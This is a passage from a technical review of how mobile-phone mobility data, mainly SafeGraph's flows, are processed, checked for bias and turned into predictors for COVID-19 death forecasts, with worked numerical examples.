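|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 667 | 667 |
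| 2 | 20 | 40 | 267 | 533 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 133 | 0 |

The effect on trends is worse than on any single week. If visitors from each block group fall from five to two, movement drops by 60%, but the data show a drop of 20%. If they fall from two to one, movement halves, but the data show it stopping. A forecasting model trained on such a series would learn a false relationship between movement and deaths, especially in rural areas and on long routes, where most counts are small.

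The Stanford guide gives the real example of a San Jose bagel shop with 20 tracked visitors in one week. The data list three home block groups with four visitors each, which could mean 6 to 12 people in total, so 8 to 14 visitors have no recorded origin and cannot appear in any flow. The guide also describes a preschool that had only one visitor, but its single listed block group apparently showed four. The noise probably raised the count from one to two, and the rounding then raised it to four.

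Missing origins also make some used routes appear to have zero traffic. *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* (2024) estimates hourly movement from SafeGraph's weekly and monthly totals and treats these false zeros as a problem its method must handle.

Some of the loss is avoidable. SafeGraph also counts visitors to each place by home tract, and it applies the minimum of two to the tract as a whole. Ten block groups in the same tract with one visitor each would then appear as ten visitors from that tract, apart from the noise. SafeGraph recommends the tract counts to users who do not need block groups. Kang and colleagues started from block groups, although the smallest area in their dataset is the tract.

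The daily flows follow different rules. SafeGraph does not round small daily counts up to four, and it does not list the flows between block groups among the daily fields with added noise. However, it leaves out any origin with fewer than five phones. Pullano, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2025) used the same daily data in *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics* and also mention a minimum of two devices.

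The two sets of rules may explain an oddity in the Wisconsin data. Kang and colleagues matched their county flows with a census table of commuting. The daily flows for Monday, April 6, 2020, matched 92,297 pairs of counties in the table, but the weekly flows for the week beginning that day matched only 78,577, although a week should include every route used on its Monday. Five weeks earlier, the two counts were almost equal, at about 102,000 to 103,000. The gap may come partly from stops at private homes, which only the daily data include, and partly from many routes falling below the weekly minimum during the lockdown.

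SafeGraph changed its minimum in the middle of the first wave. Its *May-2020 Release Notes* (2020) explain that the company used to leave out groups of fewer than five visitors, and that adding noise allowed it to lower the minimum to two. The Stanford guide quotes a SafeGraph notice that dates the new privacy rules to the April 5 release. Unless SafeGraph reprocessed the older weeks, four visitors from a block group would appear as none in March, while two would appear as four in April, so a halving of movement would look like an increase. The monthly data show a similar distortion. Between March and April, visits fell by 39%, but the number of places with data rose by almost 395,000 because SafeGraph had also begun to include places with a single visitor.

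### Comparisons with other data

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true count of movement between US areas, so they compared their flows with other estimates. In one check, done without outside data, they compared the distributions of the visitor flows and the population flows and found them almost proportional. R² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) was 0.96 for counties, 0.95 for states and 0.87 for tracts. Because the population flows are the visitor flows times a multiplier, this result shows only that the multipliers do not distort the overall pattern much.

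The other checks use correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The strongest result comes from the ACS commuting table, which records the counties where people live and work. Its correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 with visitor flows and 0.97 to 0.99 with population flows. The scaling therefore brings the flows closer to an independent survey, which is good evidence that it helps when comparing places. Brelsford and colleagues similarly found that visits to block groups lasting more than four hours were a good proxy for the number of workers in official employment data.

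Kang and colleagues also compared their flows with two mathematical models, which researchers often use when they have no data on travel. In a gravity model, travel between two counties increases with their populations and decreases with distance:

flow(i, j) = k · P(i) · P(j) / d(i, j)^β

P is the population or number of phones, d is the distance, and k and β are numbers fitted to the data. With a β of 1, a county twice as far away gets half as many visitors. Kang and colleagues fitted the model separately for each week from March to May 2020 and found a β of 0.85 to 1.00, with higher values during the lockdown, when people made fewer long trips. The formula gives the same flow in both directions, so it cannot represent a suburb that sends many commuters to a city but receives few from it. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.65 with the population flows.

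A radiation model has a direction, and it includes the people who live in between:

flow(i, j) = T(i) · m(i) · n(j) / [(m(i) + s(i, j)) · (m(i) + n(j) + s(i, j))]

Here T(i) is the number of phones that leave home in county i, m(i) and n(j) are the numbers of phones in counties i and j, and s(i, j) is the number of phones in other counties that are no farther from i than j is. The idea is that people usually find what they need in the nearest suitable place. If county i has 100,000 phones, county j has 50,000, and there are none in between, a third of i's travelers go to j. If there are 350,000 phones in between, only about 2% do. The correlation between this model's flows and the population flows was about 0.75.

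These results are hard to interpret because they compare the flows with a model's estimates, not with measured movement. A correlation of 0.56 may mean that the flows are wrong or, more likely, that the gravity model is too simple. The comparison is also not independent, because Kang and colleagues fitted the gravity model to SafeGraph's visitor flows.

### Why high correlations say little about change

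A forecaster needs to know how much movement rose or fell since last week. Kang and colleagues' correlations instead mostly measure whether the busy routes in their data are also busy in other datasets. Their results for four weeks show the difference between these two measures.

| Week beginning (2020) | Phones that left home on an average day | Visitor flows and commuting | Population flows and commuting | Population flows and radiation model |
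|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 78% | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.755 |
| April 6 | 57% | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.749 |
| May 11 | 64% | 0.917 | 0.977 | 0.756 |
| May 25 | 67% | 0.915 | 0.974 | 0.756 |

Between early March and early April, the share of phones that left home fell by more than a quarter. The commuting table describes normal times and did not change, but its correlation with the population flows fell only from 0.984 to 0.981. Kang and colleagues attribute the declines in correlation to people moving less under stay-at-home orders. However, both commuting correlations were lowest in late May, when people were moving again.

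A mobility dataset can correlate strongly with the true flows and still be inaccurate, for two reasons. First, correlation doesn't change when every flow is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the true flows on three routes are 10,000, 1,000 and 100 people, and a lockdown cuts them to 5,000, 500 and 50. A dataset that still contained the old numbers would be wrong by a factor of two on every route, but its correlation with the true flows would be exactly 1. Second, flows between large neighboring counties are thousands of times larger than most others, so they dominate the calculation, and errors on small routes hardly affect it.

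The pattern of travel was much more stable than its volume. Pullano and colleagues found that daily visits in SafeGraph's data fell from 45 million to around 25 million in April 2020. They also fitted a gravity model to travel between counties for every month from January 2019 to March 2021, and the correlation stayed close to 0.62 throughout. Correlations across routes measure only the pattern of travel, not its volume.

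The comparison with Descartes Labs is closer to what a forecaster needs because it follows movement over time. Kang and colleagues summed the daily flows in five metropolitan areas and compared the totals with the Descartes index of distance traveled. The correlations ranged from 0.92 in Houston to 0.98 in New York. But the period from March 2020 contained one very large fall followed by a partial recovery, and almost any two measures of movement that captured it would be highly correlated. Both series also come from phone locations, so they may share errors, for instance if people who stay at home use fewer apps. The test also covers only the totals for large cities, not the flows between particular counties.

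In late 2021, Noi, Rudolph and Dodge wrote in *Assessing COVID-induced changes in spatiotemporal structure of mobility in the United States* that no one had studied how accurate or variable the pandemic's mobility metrics were. A stricter test of the Wisconsin flows would compare each route's week-to-week percentage change with that of an independent count, excluding the weeks of the first lockdown. Traffic counters on roads between counties could provide such a count, though only for vehicles.

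## Checking whom the phone data represent

Scaling a visitor flow up to the whole population gives a correct estimate only if an area's tracked residents travel as much as its other residents. Data companies do not publish the ages or incomes of phone owners, so outsiders cannot check this directly. Researchers have instead compared phone counts with the census, recorded visits with official headcounts, and companies' datasets with one another. Their results concern visits and simulated infections, so any conclusion about death forecasts is an inference.

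### How many phones, and where

The sampling rate is the easiest to check because it requires only phone counts and population figures. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, calculated it for SafeGraph's panel in every month from 2018 to 2022. SafeGraph tracked 7.5% of the US population on average, but the rate fell from 13.4% in May 2022 to 4.9% by July, the lowest in the five years. Li and colleagues suspect that a disruption at a data supplier caused the drop.

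A forecaster who used raw visitor counts would mistake this break for a collapse in travel. Suppose 100,000 people live in a county and 20% of them visit a neighboring county in both months. SafeGraph would count 2,680 visitors in May and 980 in July, a fall of 63%. If the forecaster's model used the logarithm of the flow with a coefficient of 0.5, its death forecast would drop by about 40%, although nobody had changed their behavior. Dividing each count by that month's sampling rate gives 20,000 visitors both times, but only if the people whose phones left the panel traveled as much as those who remained.

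Sampling rates also differed between places. Many block groups in the South had rates above 10%, while rates below 5% were concentrated in densely populated parts of the Northeast and West. SafeGraph tracked a smaller share of rural residents than of city residents until late 2019, and a larger share afterward. Raw counts would therefore exaggerate rural movement relative to urban movement in 2020.

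The number of phones in a county correlated strongly with its population, with coefficients above 0.97 for urban counties and above 0.91 for rural ones. As with the flow correlations discussed earlier, high values are easy to get because US counties range from fewer than a hundred people to about ten million. The correlation was also high in 2022, when the national sampling rate fell by almost two-thirds in two months.

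Phone counts matched population less closely in small areas. In urban census tracts, population explained 65% of the variation in phone counts in 2018 but only 38% in 2022. In rural tracts the figure stayed between 68% and 74%. For block groups, SafeGraph reported a correlation of 0.18 in October 2019. Lower values are partly inevitable for tracts and block groups, because population varies less among small areas. But that does not explain the decline in urban tracts, which suggests that SafeGraph's phones became less evenly spread across cities. Forecasters who work with counties can rely on the phone counts more than those who work with neighborhoods.

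### Which neighborhoods the phones come from

Li and colleagues also estimated how well the panel represented 23 population groups. Because they did not know who owned each phone, they assumed that the phones in a block group had the same mix of owners as the block group's population. If 30% of residents were Hispanic, they counted 30% of the phones as belonging to Hispanic people. They then added up the phones for each state or county and compared the group's share with the census:

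bias(g) = [Σ D(c) · p(g, c) / Σ D(c)] ÷ [Σ P(c) · p(g, c) / Σ P(c)] − 1

Here D(c) is the number of phones in block group c, P(c) is its population and p(g, c) is the share of its residents in group g. A value of −0.05 means the group's share of the panel is 5% smaller than its share of the population. The table gives the median across states as a percentage.

| Group | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
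| Hispanic | +2.5% | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Black | +8.8% | −4.6% | −7.1% |
| Adults without a high school diploma | −1.2% | −4.5% | 0.0% |
| Household income under $20,000 | +2.3% | −3.6% | +1.4% |
| Household income over $100,000 | −0.6% | +2.9% | −1.7% |
| Over 65 | −1.0% | +1.9% | +2.4% |

Hispanic people, low-income households and people with less education were generally the least well represented, especially after the pandemic began. Most of the medians are small, but places differ widely. In 2020 the figure for Hispanic residents ranged from −16% to +7% across states, and from −66% to +57% across urban counties.

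A bias of a few percent in the panel's makeup has little effect on an estimated flow. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and 40% of its members travel, compared with 20% of everyone else, so that 24% of people travel overall. If the panel includes 6% too few members of the group, the estimate is 23.8%. For a forecaster, changes in the bias between years are more worrying than its size in any one year, because the panel's makeup shifted at the same time as people's behavior.

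This method can detect only the bias that arises when a company tracks a larger share of people in some block groups than in others. Scaling each block group to its own population reduces this bias to exactly zero, because it replaces D(c) with P(c) in the formula. The bias that remains after scaling arises when the tracked people within a block group are not typical of it, and the method cannot detect this.

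The table's figures for people over 65 don't establish that older people own the tracked phones, because they would look the same if every phone in neighborhoods with many older residents belonged to a 25-year-old. Li and colleagues suggest that older people may now use phones as much as others do, or may agree to location tracking more readily. In 2019, however, 53% of US adults over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 96% of those under 30.

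### An audit against voter records

To test for bias within areas, researchers need records of how many people visited a place and who they were. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used polling places in North Carolina. The state's records show who voted in person on election day in November 2018, and a voter-file company supplied each voter's age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data.

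Polling places are often churches, community centers or fire stations, which also have other visitors. Coston and colleagues estimated this other traffic by averaging SafeGraph's counts for the days before and after the election, and subtracted it from the election-day count. They left out schools, where the method gave negative numbers of voters. They divided the remaining count at each polling place by the number of people who voted there, and called the result coverage.

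SafeGraph's data clearly showed the election, but not how many people voted at any one polling place. Where it recorded 20 extra phones, the actual number of voters ranged from about 300 to 2,300. Coverage was lower at polling places with a larger share of voters over 65, with a rank correlation (which compares orderings rather than amounts) of −0.14, and at those with a larger share of non-white voters, with a rank correlation of −0.11. These correlations are weak, but when the researchers split the polling places at the median share of older voters and the median share of non-white voters, the differences between groups were large.

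| Polling places with | Share of voters | Share of extra phones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer older and fewer non-white voters | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Fewer older and more non-white voters | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| More older and fewer non-white voters | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| More older and more non-white voters | 21% | 13% | −37% |

A voter at a polling place in the first row was about twice as likely to appear in SafeGraph's data as one in the last row. (The differences come from unrounded shares.)

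The buildings where people voted could have produced this pattern. If older people tended to vote in places with unusual everyday traffic, coverage would seem to vary with age even if SafeGraph tracked everyone equally. Coston and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays in October and November. For both age and race, the correlation on election day was lower than on any of those 40 days. When they analyzed age and race together, the result for race was the second lowest of the 41 days, which is weaker evidence that the buildings were not the cause.

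The audit covers only one state on one day, more than a year before the pandemic. It compares polling places rather than individuals, so it cannot show whether older people are less likely to carry a tracked phone or whether they live where reception is poor. Coston and colleagues also used SafeGraph's raw visits, so some of the gap may come from differences in sampling rates between neighborhoods. Scaling would remove those differences, but the audit does not show how much of the gap would remain.

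Age is the more important of the two findings for forecasting deaths, because the risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age. A panel with too few older people mostly tracks the movements of people likely to survive an infection. It can still be useful, since younger people infect older ones, but it may miss changes in how carefully older people avoid exposure.

### Panels that shrink when people stay home

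The number of phones in a panel can depend on how much people move. Li and colleagues found that SafeGraph's sampling rate fell after March 2020 and kept falling until October 2021. They suggest that people who went out less also used fewer apps that share their location. Brelsford and colleagues explain that phones enter and leave the panel as people install apps, use them or change their settings, and that some phones may appear only while a particular app is in use.

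Suppose SafeGraph tracks 1,000 phones in a town, and 700 of their owners go out on a normal day. During a lockdown only 350 do, so the share going out falls from 70% to 35%. If 300 of the people at home stop using their apps, SafeGraph receives data from only 700 phones. Dividing 350 by 700 gives 50%, which makes the lockdown's effect look much smaller than it was. Dividing by all 1,000 phones gives the correct 35%.

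But if the 300 phones had disappeared because a popular app stopped sharing data, their owners would have included both people who went out and people who stayed home. SafeGraph would record about 245 people going out. Dividing by the 700 active phones would correctly give 35%, while dividing by 1,000 would give 24.5%. A forecaster therefore needs to know why phones disappeared before choosing the denominator, but data companies rarely explain this.

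Real changes in population cause a similar problem. *Passive surveillance assesses compliance with COVID-19 behavioural restrictions* used SafeGraph's data for Centre County, Pennsylvania, which has a large university. The number of phones per week ranged from 2,933 to 7,831 during 2020. The county's census population is fixed all year, so the multiplier that turns phones into people would be 2.7 times as high in the week with the fewest phones as in the week with the most. Part of that difference would correctly compensate for phones that had stopped reporting, but the rest would count students who had gone home as if they were still in the county and traveling as much as the people who stayed.

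*Insights into population behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* found signs of such moves by counting phones that were active but never near their assigned home. In one cluster of neighborhoods, the share of these phones was high in March 2020 and fell sharply on April 1 and May 1, when SafeGraph updated home locations. The owners had probably moved weeks before the updates, like the student who left campus in the earlier example.

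### When a constant bias cancels

A biased panel can misestimate the size of a flow, although an index built from it may still be unbiased. For example, an area might have 600 younger people, 30% of whom travel in a given week, and 400 older people, 10% of whom do. The true flow is 180 + 40, or 220 people. If a company tracks 100 phones there, 90 belonging to younger people and 10 to older people, then on average 27 + 1, or 28, of these phones travel. Multiplying by 10 to scale up to all 1,000 residents gives an estimate of 280 people, which is 27% too high.

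| | Younger people who travel | Older people who travel | True flow | Estimated flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 10% | 220 | 280 |
| Both groups halve their travel | 15% | 5% | 110 (50% of before) | 140 (50% of before) |
| Older people cut back more | 15% | 2% | 98 (45% of before) | 137 (49% of before) |

If both groups cut their travel by the same proportion, the estimate remains 27% too high, but an index relative to the earlier week is correct. If older people cut back more than younger people, the estimate becomes 40% too high and the index understates the fall in travel. The index is also wrong if people travel as before but the company changes its mix of apps. With 80 younger and 20 older phones, the estimate for the first week would be 260 instead of 280, an apparent fall of 7%.

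In a regression on the logarithm of the flow, a constant bias has no effect on the forecast. If the estimated flow is k times the true flow F, then log(k · F) = log k + log F, and log k becomes part of the intercept. A model that pools many counties needs a separate intercept for each one, because k varies between them. The bias does matter in transmission models that use the flow as the number of people arriving. In the example, 280 people would arrive instead of 220, and some of them could bring infection.

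The error in the last row of the table is only four percentage points, small compared with a fall of more than half, so an index from this panel would still show the first lockdown clearly. But later in the pandemic, movement usually changed by a few percent from week to week, and a shift in the panel could easily change the index by as much.

### Differences between providers

Forecasters can roughly gauge the total error by comparing data from companies that collect it in different ways. *Distorted insights from human mobility data* (Gallotti, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2024) compares seven sources covering more than 500 million people in 145 countries. For the US, it compares flows between counties from the location data company Cuebiq, the census commuting table and the Wisconsin dataset built from SafeGraph's data. A link in the table is a pair of counties with a recorded flow in one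 direction.

| Source | Links between US counties | Average links from each county |
|---|---|---|
| Cuebiq | 60,181 | 20 |
| Census commuting table | 131,391 | 42 |
| SafeGraph (Wisconsin flows) | 1,574,604 | 507 |

The SafeGraph flows contain 26 times as many links as Cuebiq's. One likely reason is that SafeGraph connects every visited place directly to the visitor's home, however far away. Someone from Ohio who visits a museum and a restaurant in Florida is recorded as making two visits from Ohio and none within Florida. Cuebiq's flows consist mostly of short and medium-length daily trips.

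Gallotti and colleagues also compared how far people traveled according to each source. The differences between sources were larger than the change within a source when Italy and the US locked down in 2020. If a forecaster switched providers mid-series, the switch could therefore change the model's input more than the lockdown did. Training a model on one company's flows and running it on another's would create the same problem.

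Trends over time agree better. Ananyev, Poyker and Tian (2021), in *The safest time to fly*, measured how much Americans reduced their movement in spring 2020 using data from Facebook and Unacast, a location data company. They report that Facebook's users were younger and more urban than the population, while Unacast's panel overrepresented people from high-income neighborhoods. Yet the two measures of reduced movement were strongly correlated across counties in the 14 states and Washington, DC, for which they had Facebook data.

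*Anonymised and aggregated crowd level mobility data from mobile phones* reports similar agreement in the UK between data from Facebook and the mobile operator O2, with some local differences. This comparison is more informative than the earlier one with Descartes Labs, because an operator's records don't depend on which apps people use. But both studies cover the first lockdowns, so they don't show whether two providers would agree on a 3% rise in an ordinary week.

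### What biased flows do to simulated epidemics

Several groups have run epidemic simulations on different versions of the same travel data. The simulations model infections, not deaths, and they show how sensitive a model is to the travel flows it uses, but not which version of the data is closest to reality.

Gallotti and colleagues used a model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered and move between places according to the flows. The SafeGraph and census flows produced the same US epidemic, although one dataset had 12 times as many links as the other. Cuebiq's flows produced an epidemic with two peaks. The number of links therefore seems to matter less than whether the data include long trips, which let a disease spread directly to distant regions.

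Gallotti and colleagues removed small flows from Cuebiq's data, as companies do to protect privacy, and raised the minimum flow size step by step. The distribution of travel distances hardly changed, but the simulated US epidemic arrived later with every step. In Italy the peak was lower but not later, probably because the country is smaller. They estimate that Facebook leaves out flows of fewer than about 10 users, and the Google flows they discuss leave out those below 100 users a week. A forecaster who relies on such data early in an epidemic may expect infections and deaths to reach remote areas later than they do.

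Even if a phone panel included everyone, the people who travel would differ from those who stay. Liu, Holme and colleagues (2024), in *Nonrepresentativeness of Human Mobility Data and its Impact on Modeling Dynamics*, studied travel between Chinese cities in January and February 2020 using data from 318 million phone users. People in their twenties and thirties made up 59% of travelers but only 36% of adults. The figures imply that people aged 60 and over made up about 5% of travelers and 24% of adults. Men made up 59% of travelers and 51% of the population.

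Liu and colleagues ran a COVID-19 model with age-dependent contact rates, first with the age mix of the census and then with that of the travelers. Infections peaked at 1,521 per million people per day with the census ages and 521 with the travelers' ages, and the two peaks were 46 days apart. The difference probably overstates the error in a typical forecast, because this test changed the ages of the whole modeled population, while most modelers would apply the wrong ages only to people who move between cities, who are a small part of the population. Still, a forecaster who assumes that arriving travelers are as old as the population of their home city will expect too many deaths among those travelers.

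Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues (2021), in *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling*, examined another source of error, which they call data generation bias. It arises because people who carry a phone but use it little leave few traces. The researchers used operators' call records from Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iraq, which locate a phone only when its owner makes a call or sends a text. The operators divided their customers into five equal groups by spending on calls, a good indicator of wealth. The top fifth produced about half of all recorded trips, and the bottom fifth less than 5%. In Sierra Leone, the top fifth traveled between 1,610 pairs of districts, compared with 452 for the bottom fifth.

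To correct the data, Schlosser and colleagues first resampled the trips so that each fifth contributed the same number. They then scaled each district's flows up to its population, as the Wisconsin researchers did. For districts with no customers, they used flows from a gravity model fitted to the travel of the poorest fifth. They simulated epidemics on the original and corrected data, starting from each district in turn.

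In Sierra Leone, the simulated epidemic reached districts an average of 6 days earlier with the corrected data, and up to 16 days earlier. The average was 2.7 days earlier in the Congo and 0.3 days later in Iraq. Many of the districts with earlier arrivals were remote and had few people. The national epidemic curves changed much less, so a national forecast could look accurate while local ones were wrong. In the early stage of an epidemic that doubles every week, arriving 6 days earlier means about 80% more infections on any given day.

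The correction assumes that rich and poor people make the same number of trips. Schlosser and colleagues support this with studies from Colombia and France that found no link between wealth and the distance people travel. Those studies looked at distance rather than the number of trips, and at countries other than Sierra Leone. If wealthier people there make more trips, the correction goes too far. The researchers acknowledge that no dataset of true movement exists to test the assumption.

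App-based data probably have a milder version of the same bias, because some phones in SafeGraph's panel seem to report only once a day. Scaling by the number of phones does not correct for the visits those phones miss.

### Corrections and their limits

The standard way to correct an unbalanced sample is to give more weight to underrepresented groups. In the area with 90 younger and 10 older phones, each younger phone would stand for 600 ÷ 90, or about 6.7 people, and each older phone for 400 ÷ 10, or 40. The 27 younger travelers and one older traveler would then represent 180 + 40 = 220 people, which is the true flow.

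This is harder in practice because the panel includes so few older people. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of traveling in a given week, there is a 35% chance that none of them does, in which case the estimate will be 180. If the chance of traveling falls to 2%, the chance that none of them travels rises to 82%. The weighted series has less bias but jumps by 40 people whenever one older panel member travels. Combining several areas or weeks would smooth these jumps but make the estimates less detailed or slower to produce.

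Researchers who use US data usually cannot weight individuals this way because they do not know each phone owner's age. They can give more weight to whole neighborhoods, such as those with low incomes, but this does not change which residents of each neighborhood are in the panel. Brelsford and colleagues add that weighting cannot correct for the choices that put people in the panel, such as which apps they use and how much they care about privacy. If the ten older people in the example travel twice as often as other older people, the weighted estimate is 180 + 80 = 260, which is still 18% too high.

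Another approach is to use shares instead of counts. CMU Delphi calculated the share of phones in each block group that behaved in a certain way, then took a simple average across the county. The size of the panel cancels out, so a drop in panel size like the one in 2022 would not look like a fall in movement. The simple average also keeps heavily sampled neighborhoods from dominating the result, but it gives a block group with a handful of phones the same influence as one with hundreds. The shares still depend on who owns the phones.

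Researchers with access to individual records can keep the panel fixed. *Characterizing collective physical distancing in the U.S. during the first nine months* selected about 5.5 million users from more than 40 million devices and followed them from January to September 2020. Because the panel stays the same, changes in its membership cannot be mistaken for changes in behavior. But people whose phones report steadily for nine months may travel differently from everyone else. A fixed panel also becomes outdated, and a forecaster working in real time cannot know which phones will keep reporting. The forecaster can only choose phones that have reported steadily so far and replace them from time to time.

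Counts from other sources can show how large the remaining bias is. Li and colleagues suggest comparing visits to high schools with the number of students enrolled, which could be done far more often than checks based on elections. However, a count from a school or polling place can correct the data only for that kind of place. Coverage at a high school, where almost all visitors are teenagers, is a poor guide to coverage at a nursing home. Most of these counts also arrive too late or too rarely to correct a weekly forecast, so they are more useful for choosing a phone data provider.

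The most practical step may be to run the same forecasting model with different versions of the mobility data, such as raw counts, scaled flows and another company's index. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, and Gallotti and colleagues call for using several datasets instead of one. If the resulting death forecasts differ by much less than the width of their prediction intervals, further work to correct the bias is probably not worthwhile.

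The versions can agree and still be wrong, since all of them may miss the same people. SafeGraph excludes phones that belong to children under 16, and other companies that rely on smartphone apps probably have few young children in their data too. When schools reopened, millions of children began to meet indoors every day, but such data would have missed their movement, apart from traces such as a parent's drive to school.

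## Turning flows into a predictor: delay, timing and feedback

A US county can receive visitors from hundreds of other counties every day, but the simplest forecasting model uses only one measure of movement. Forecasters therefore condense the flows into one or a few time series. They also have to match those series to deaths that occur weeks later, using only data available on the forecast date.

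### From a flow table to a few series

Forecasters usually work with the areas for which authorities report deaths. Small areas give more detail but have few deaths to learn from. A county of 50,000 people may report none in most weeks. *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US* (Woody, Tec and colleagues, 2020) predicted daily deaths for whole states. Cases are more common than deaths, so researchers can forecast them for smaller areas. *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases* (Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein, 2021) used counties. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) used the 306 US hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the region's own hospitals. The smallest region has about 125,000 people.

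Aggregating flows over large areas loses detail about movement within them. In state data, a trip from Houston to Dallas is recorded only as a trip within Texas, so the data no longer show that infection can travel between the two cities. One compromise is to calculate the predictor for each county and then average it across the state, weighting by population.

The forecaster then adds up the flows for each area. In *Revealing associations between spatial time series trends of COVID-19 incidence*, Kwon and Koylu (2023) added the people arriving from other counties to those moving within the county, because visitors can bring in the virus and residents can then spread it.

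The forecaster turns the total into an index by dividing it by its value in a baseline period. Each weekday needs its own baseline, or the usual drop in travel on Sundays will look like a response to the epidemic. Holidays can also distort the baseline. Facebook's index compares movement with February 2020 but leaves out Presidents' Day, which fell on one of that month's four Mondays. Adding up the flows before dividing is safer, because a route with two tracked phones in February and four in May shows a rise of 100%, which may be mostly rounding and noise.

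Many models use the logarithm of the mobility index, but Google reports percentage changes, and a negative value such as −40% has no logarithm. In *Weather, Mobility, and COVID-19*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, Wilson (2021) divided Google's percentages by 100 and added 1, so a change of −40% becomes 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51.

The usual way to remove the remaining weekly rhythm is a 7-day average. Delphi publishes SafeGraph's measures both with and without one because weekends differ so much from weekdays. An average of the past seven days is centered three days in the past, which shortens the lead over deaths. Centering the average on the current day avoids this but requires the next three days of data, which a forecaster does not have yet. Wilson instead used 10-day periods, expecting them to average out the weekday effects in cases and deaths. They do so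 only partly, because ten consecutive days include three days of the week twice. Vahedi and colleagues kept some of the detail lost in averaging by adding the slope of each week's values, which distinguishes a week of rising movement from a week of falling movement with the same average.

Companies also publish many measures of the same behavior. Visits to restaurants, bars and shops fell together in March 2020, so a model that includes all of them cannot separate their effects. Principal component analysis replaces such series with a few weighted sums, called components. The first preserves the most variation in the original series, and each later one preserves the most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The Dallas Fed's Mobility and Engagement Index, which Wilson used, is the first component of seven SafeGraph measures, including the share of phones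 that leave home and the share that travel more than 16 kilometers.

This method chooses the weights without looking at deaths. Park visits vary a lot with the weather and can dominate a component, especially if the forecaster has not first put all the series on the same scale. The weights should also come only from data before the forecast date.

### Importation pressure

An index cannot show whether visitors come from places with many infections. To include this, researchers multiply each flow by the level of infection at its origin and add up the results:

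pressure(j, t) = Σ F(i, j, t) · I(i, t) / N(i)

Here F(i, j, t) is the population flow from area i to area j, I(i, t) is the number of recent infections in area i, N(i) is the population of area i, and the sum runs over all origins except j. Forecasters usually have to use reported cases for I. Lu and colleagues call the product of flow and incidence "infection pressure" and note that it is useful for finding high-risk areas early. The table shows the formula applied to three hypothetical counties.

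| Origin | Population | New cases last week | Visitors to A | Visitors to B | Visitors to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 1,000,000 | 5,000 (0.5%) | – | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| County B | 200,000 | 200 (0.1%) | 20,000 | – | 6,000 |
| County C | 50,000 | 10 (0.02%) | 3,000 | 4,000 | – |
| **Importation pressure** | | | **20.6** | **40.8** | **11** |

County C's pressure is 1,000 × 0.5% + 6,000 × 0.1% = 5 + 6 = 11. It receives six times as many visitors from B as from A, but almost half of its pressure comes from A. County A receives the most visitors of the three but has half as much pressure as B. Pressure per 100,000 residents is highest in C, at 22, compared with about 20 in B and 2 in A.

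The result is roughly the number of infected people who arrive, if travelers are as likely to be infected as others from their home area. *Examining the COVID-19 case growth rate due to visitor vs. local mobility*, which applied the same product to travel between and within US states, makes a similar assumption. If authorities everywhere detect a quarter of infections, the pressure is too low by a factor of four everywhere, and the model's coefficient compensates. If county A tests more than county B, however, A will seem more dangerous relative to B than it is. The formula also leaves out the 3,000 residents of C who visit A and may bring the virus home. A forecaster can add a second term for them, using flows in the opposite direction.

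Vahedi and colleagues used a different version, called Flow Proximity to Cases. For each pair of counties, they added the flows in both directions and divided by the product of the two counties' phone counts. They used these values as weights in an average of other counties' cases per 10,000 people. If the phone counts are proportional to population, the average for county C is about 13. Because the weights always add up to 1, halving all travel leaves the average at 13 but cuts importation pressure from 11 to 5.5. The measure therefore reflects where a county's contacts are but not how many it has. Vahedi and colleagues chose the formula to match an index of Facebook friendships, and acknowledge that this may have made the phone data less useful.

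Importation pressure also rises almost everywhere during a national wave, whether or not the flows are informative, so travel could appear to predict a rise that any measure of national infections would have predicted. *Pooling Mobility Obscures Epidemic Invasion Routes* (2026), which models when infection first reaches an area, includes the national infection level as a separate term for comparison and refits the model after shuffling the origins of the flows. If real flows do no better than shuffled ones, data on where visitors come from are not improving the model's predictions. Both checks would also suit a model of deaths.

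The model in that paper has separate coefficients for air travel and commuting. This is useful when two sources of flows count people differently, because the coefficients absorb the difference in units. A larger coefficient for one kind of travel therefore does not show that it is more dangerous.

The delay before deaths is probably longer for importation than for local movement, because a few infected visitors rarely lead to many deaths until after several rounds of local transmission. The case counts in the formula also reflect infections from a week or more earlier.

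### Weighting past movement by the delay to death

To allow for the varying time from infection to death, Woody and colleagues used a kernel, a set of weights that determines how much each past day counts:

predictor(t) = Σ w(l) · M(t − l)

M(t − l) is movement l days before day t, and the weights w(l) add up to 1. They follow a bell curve centered on a lag of 23.5 days, with a standard deviation of 6 days. Woody and colleagues took this timing from published estimates of the time from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to death. About 43% of the weight falls on movement 21 to 28 days earlier, 28% on movement 14 to 21 days earlier and 20% on movement 28 to 35 days earlier.

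If movement falls overnight from 100 to 50 and stays there, the predictor is still 97 two weeks later, then 83 after three weeks, 61 after four and 51 after five. After a sudden lockdown, a model with this predictor would therefore forecast a gradual fall in deaths, which is more realistic than a drop on a single day.

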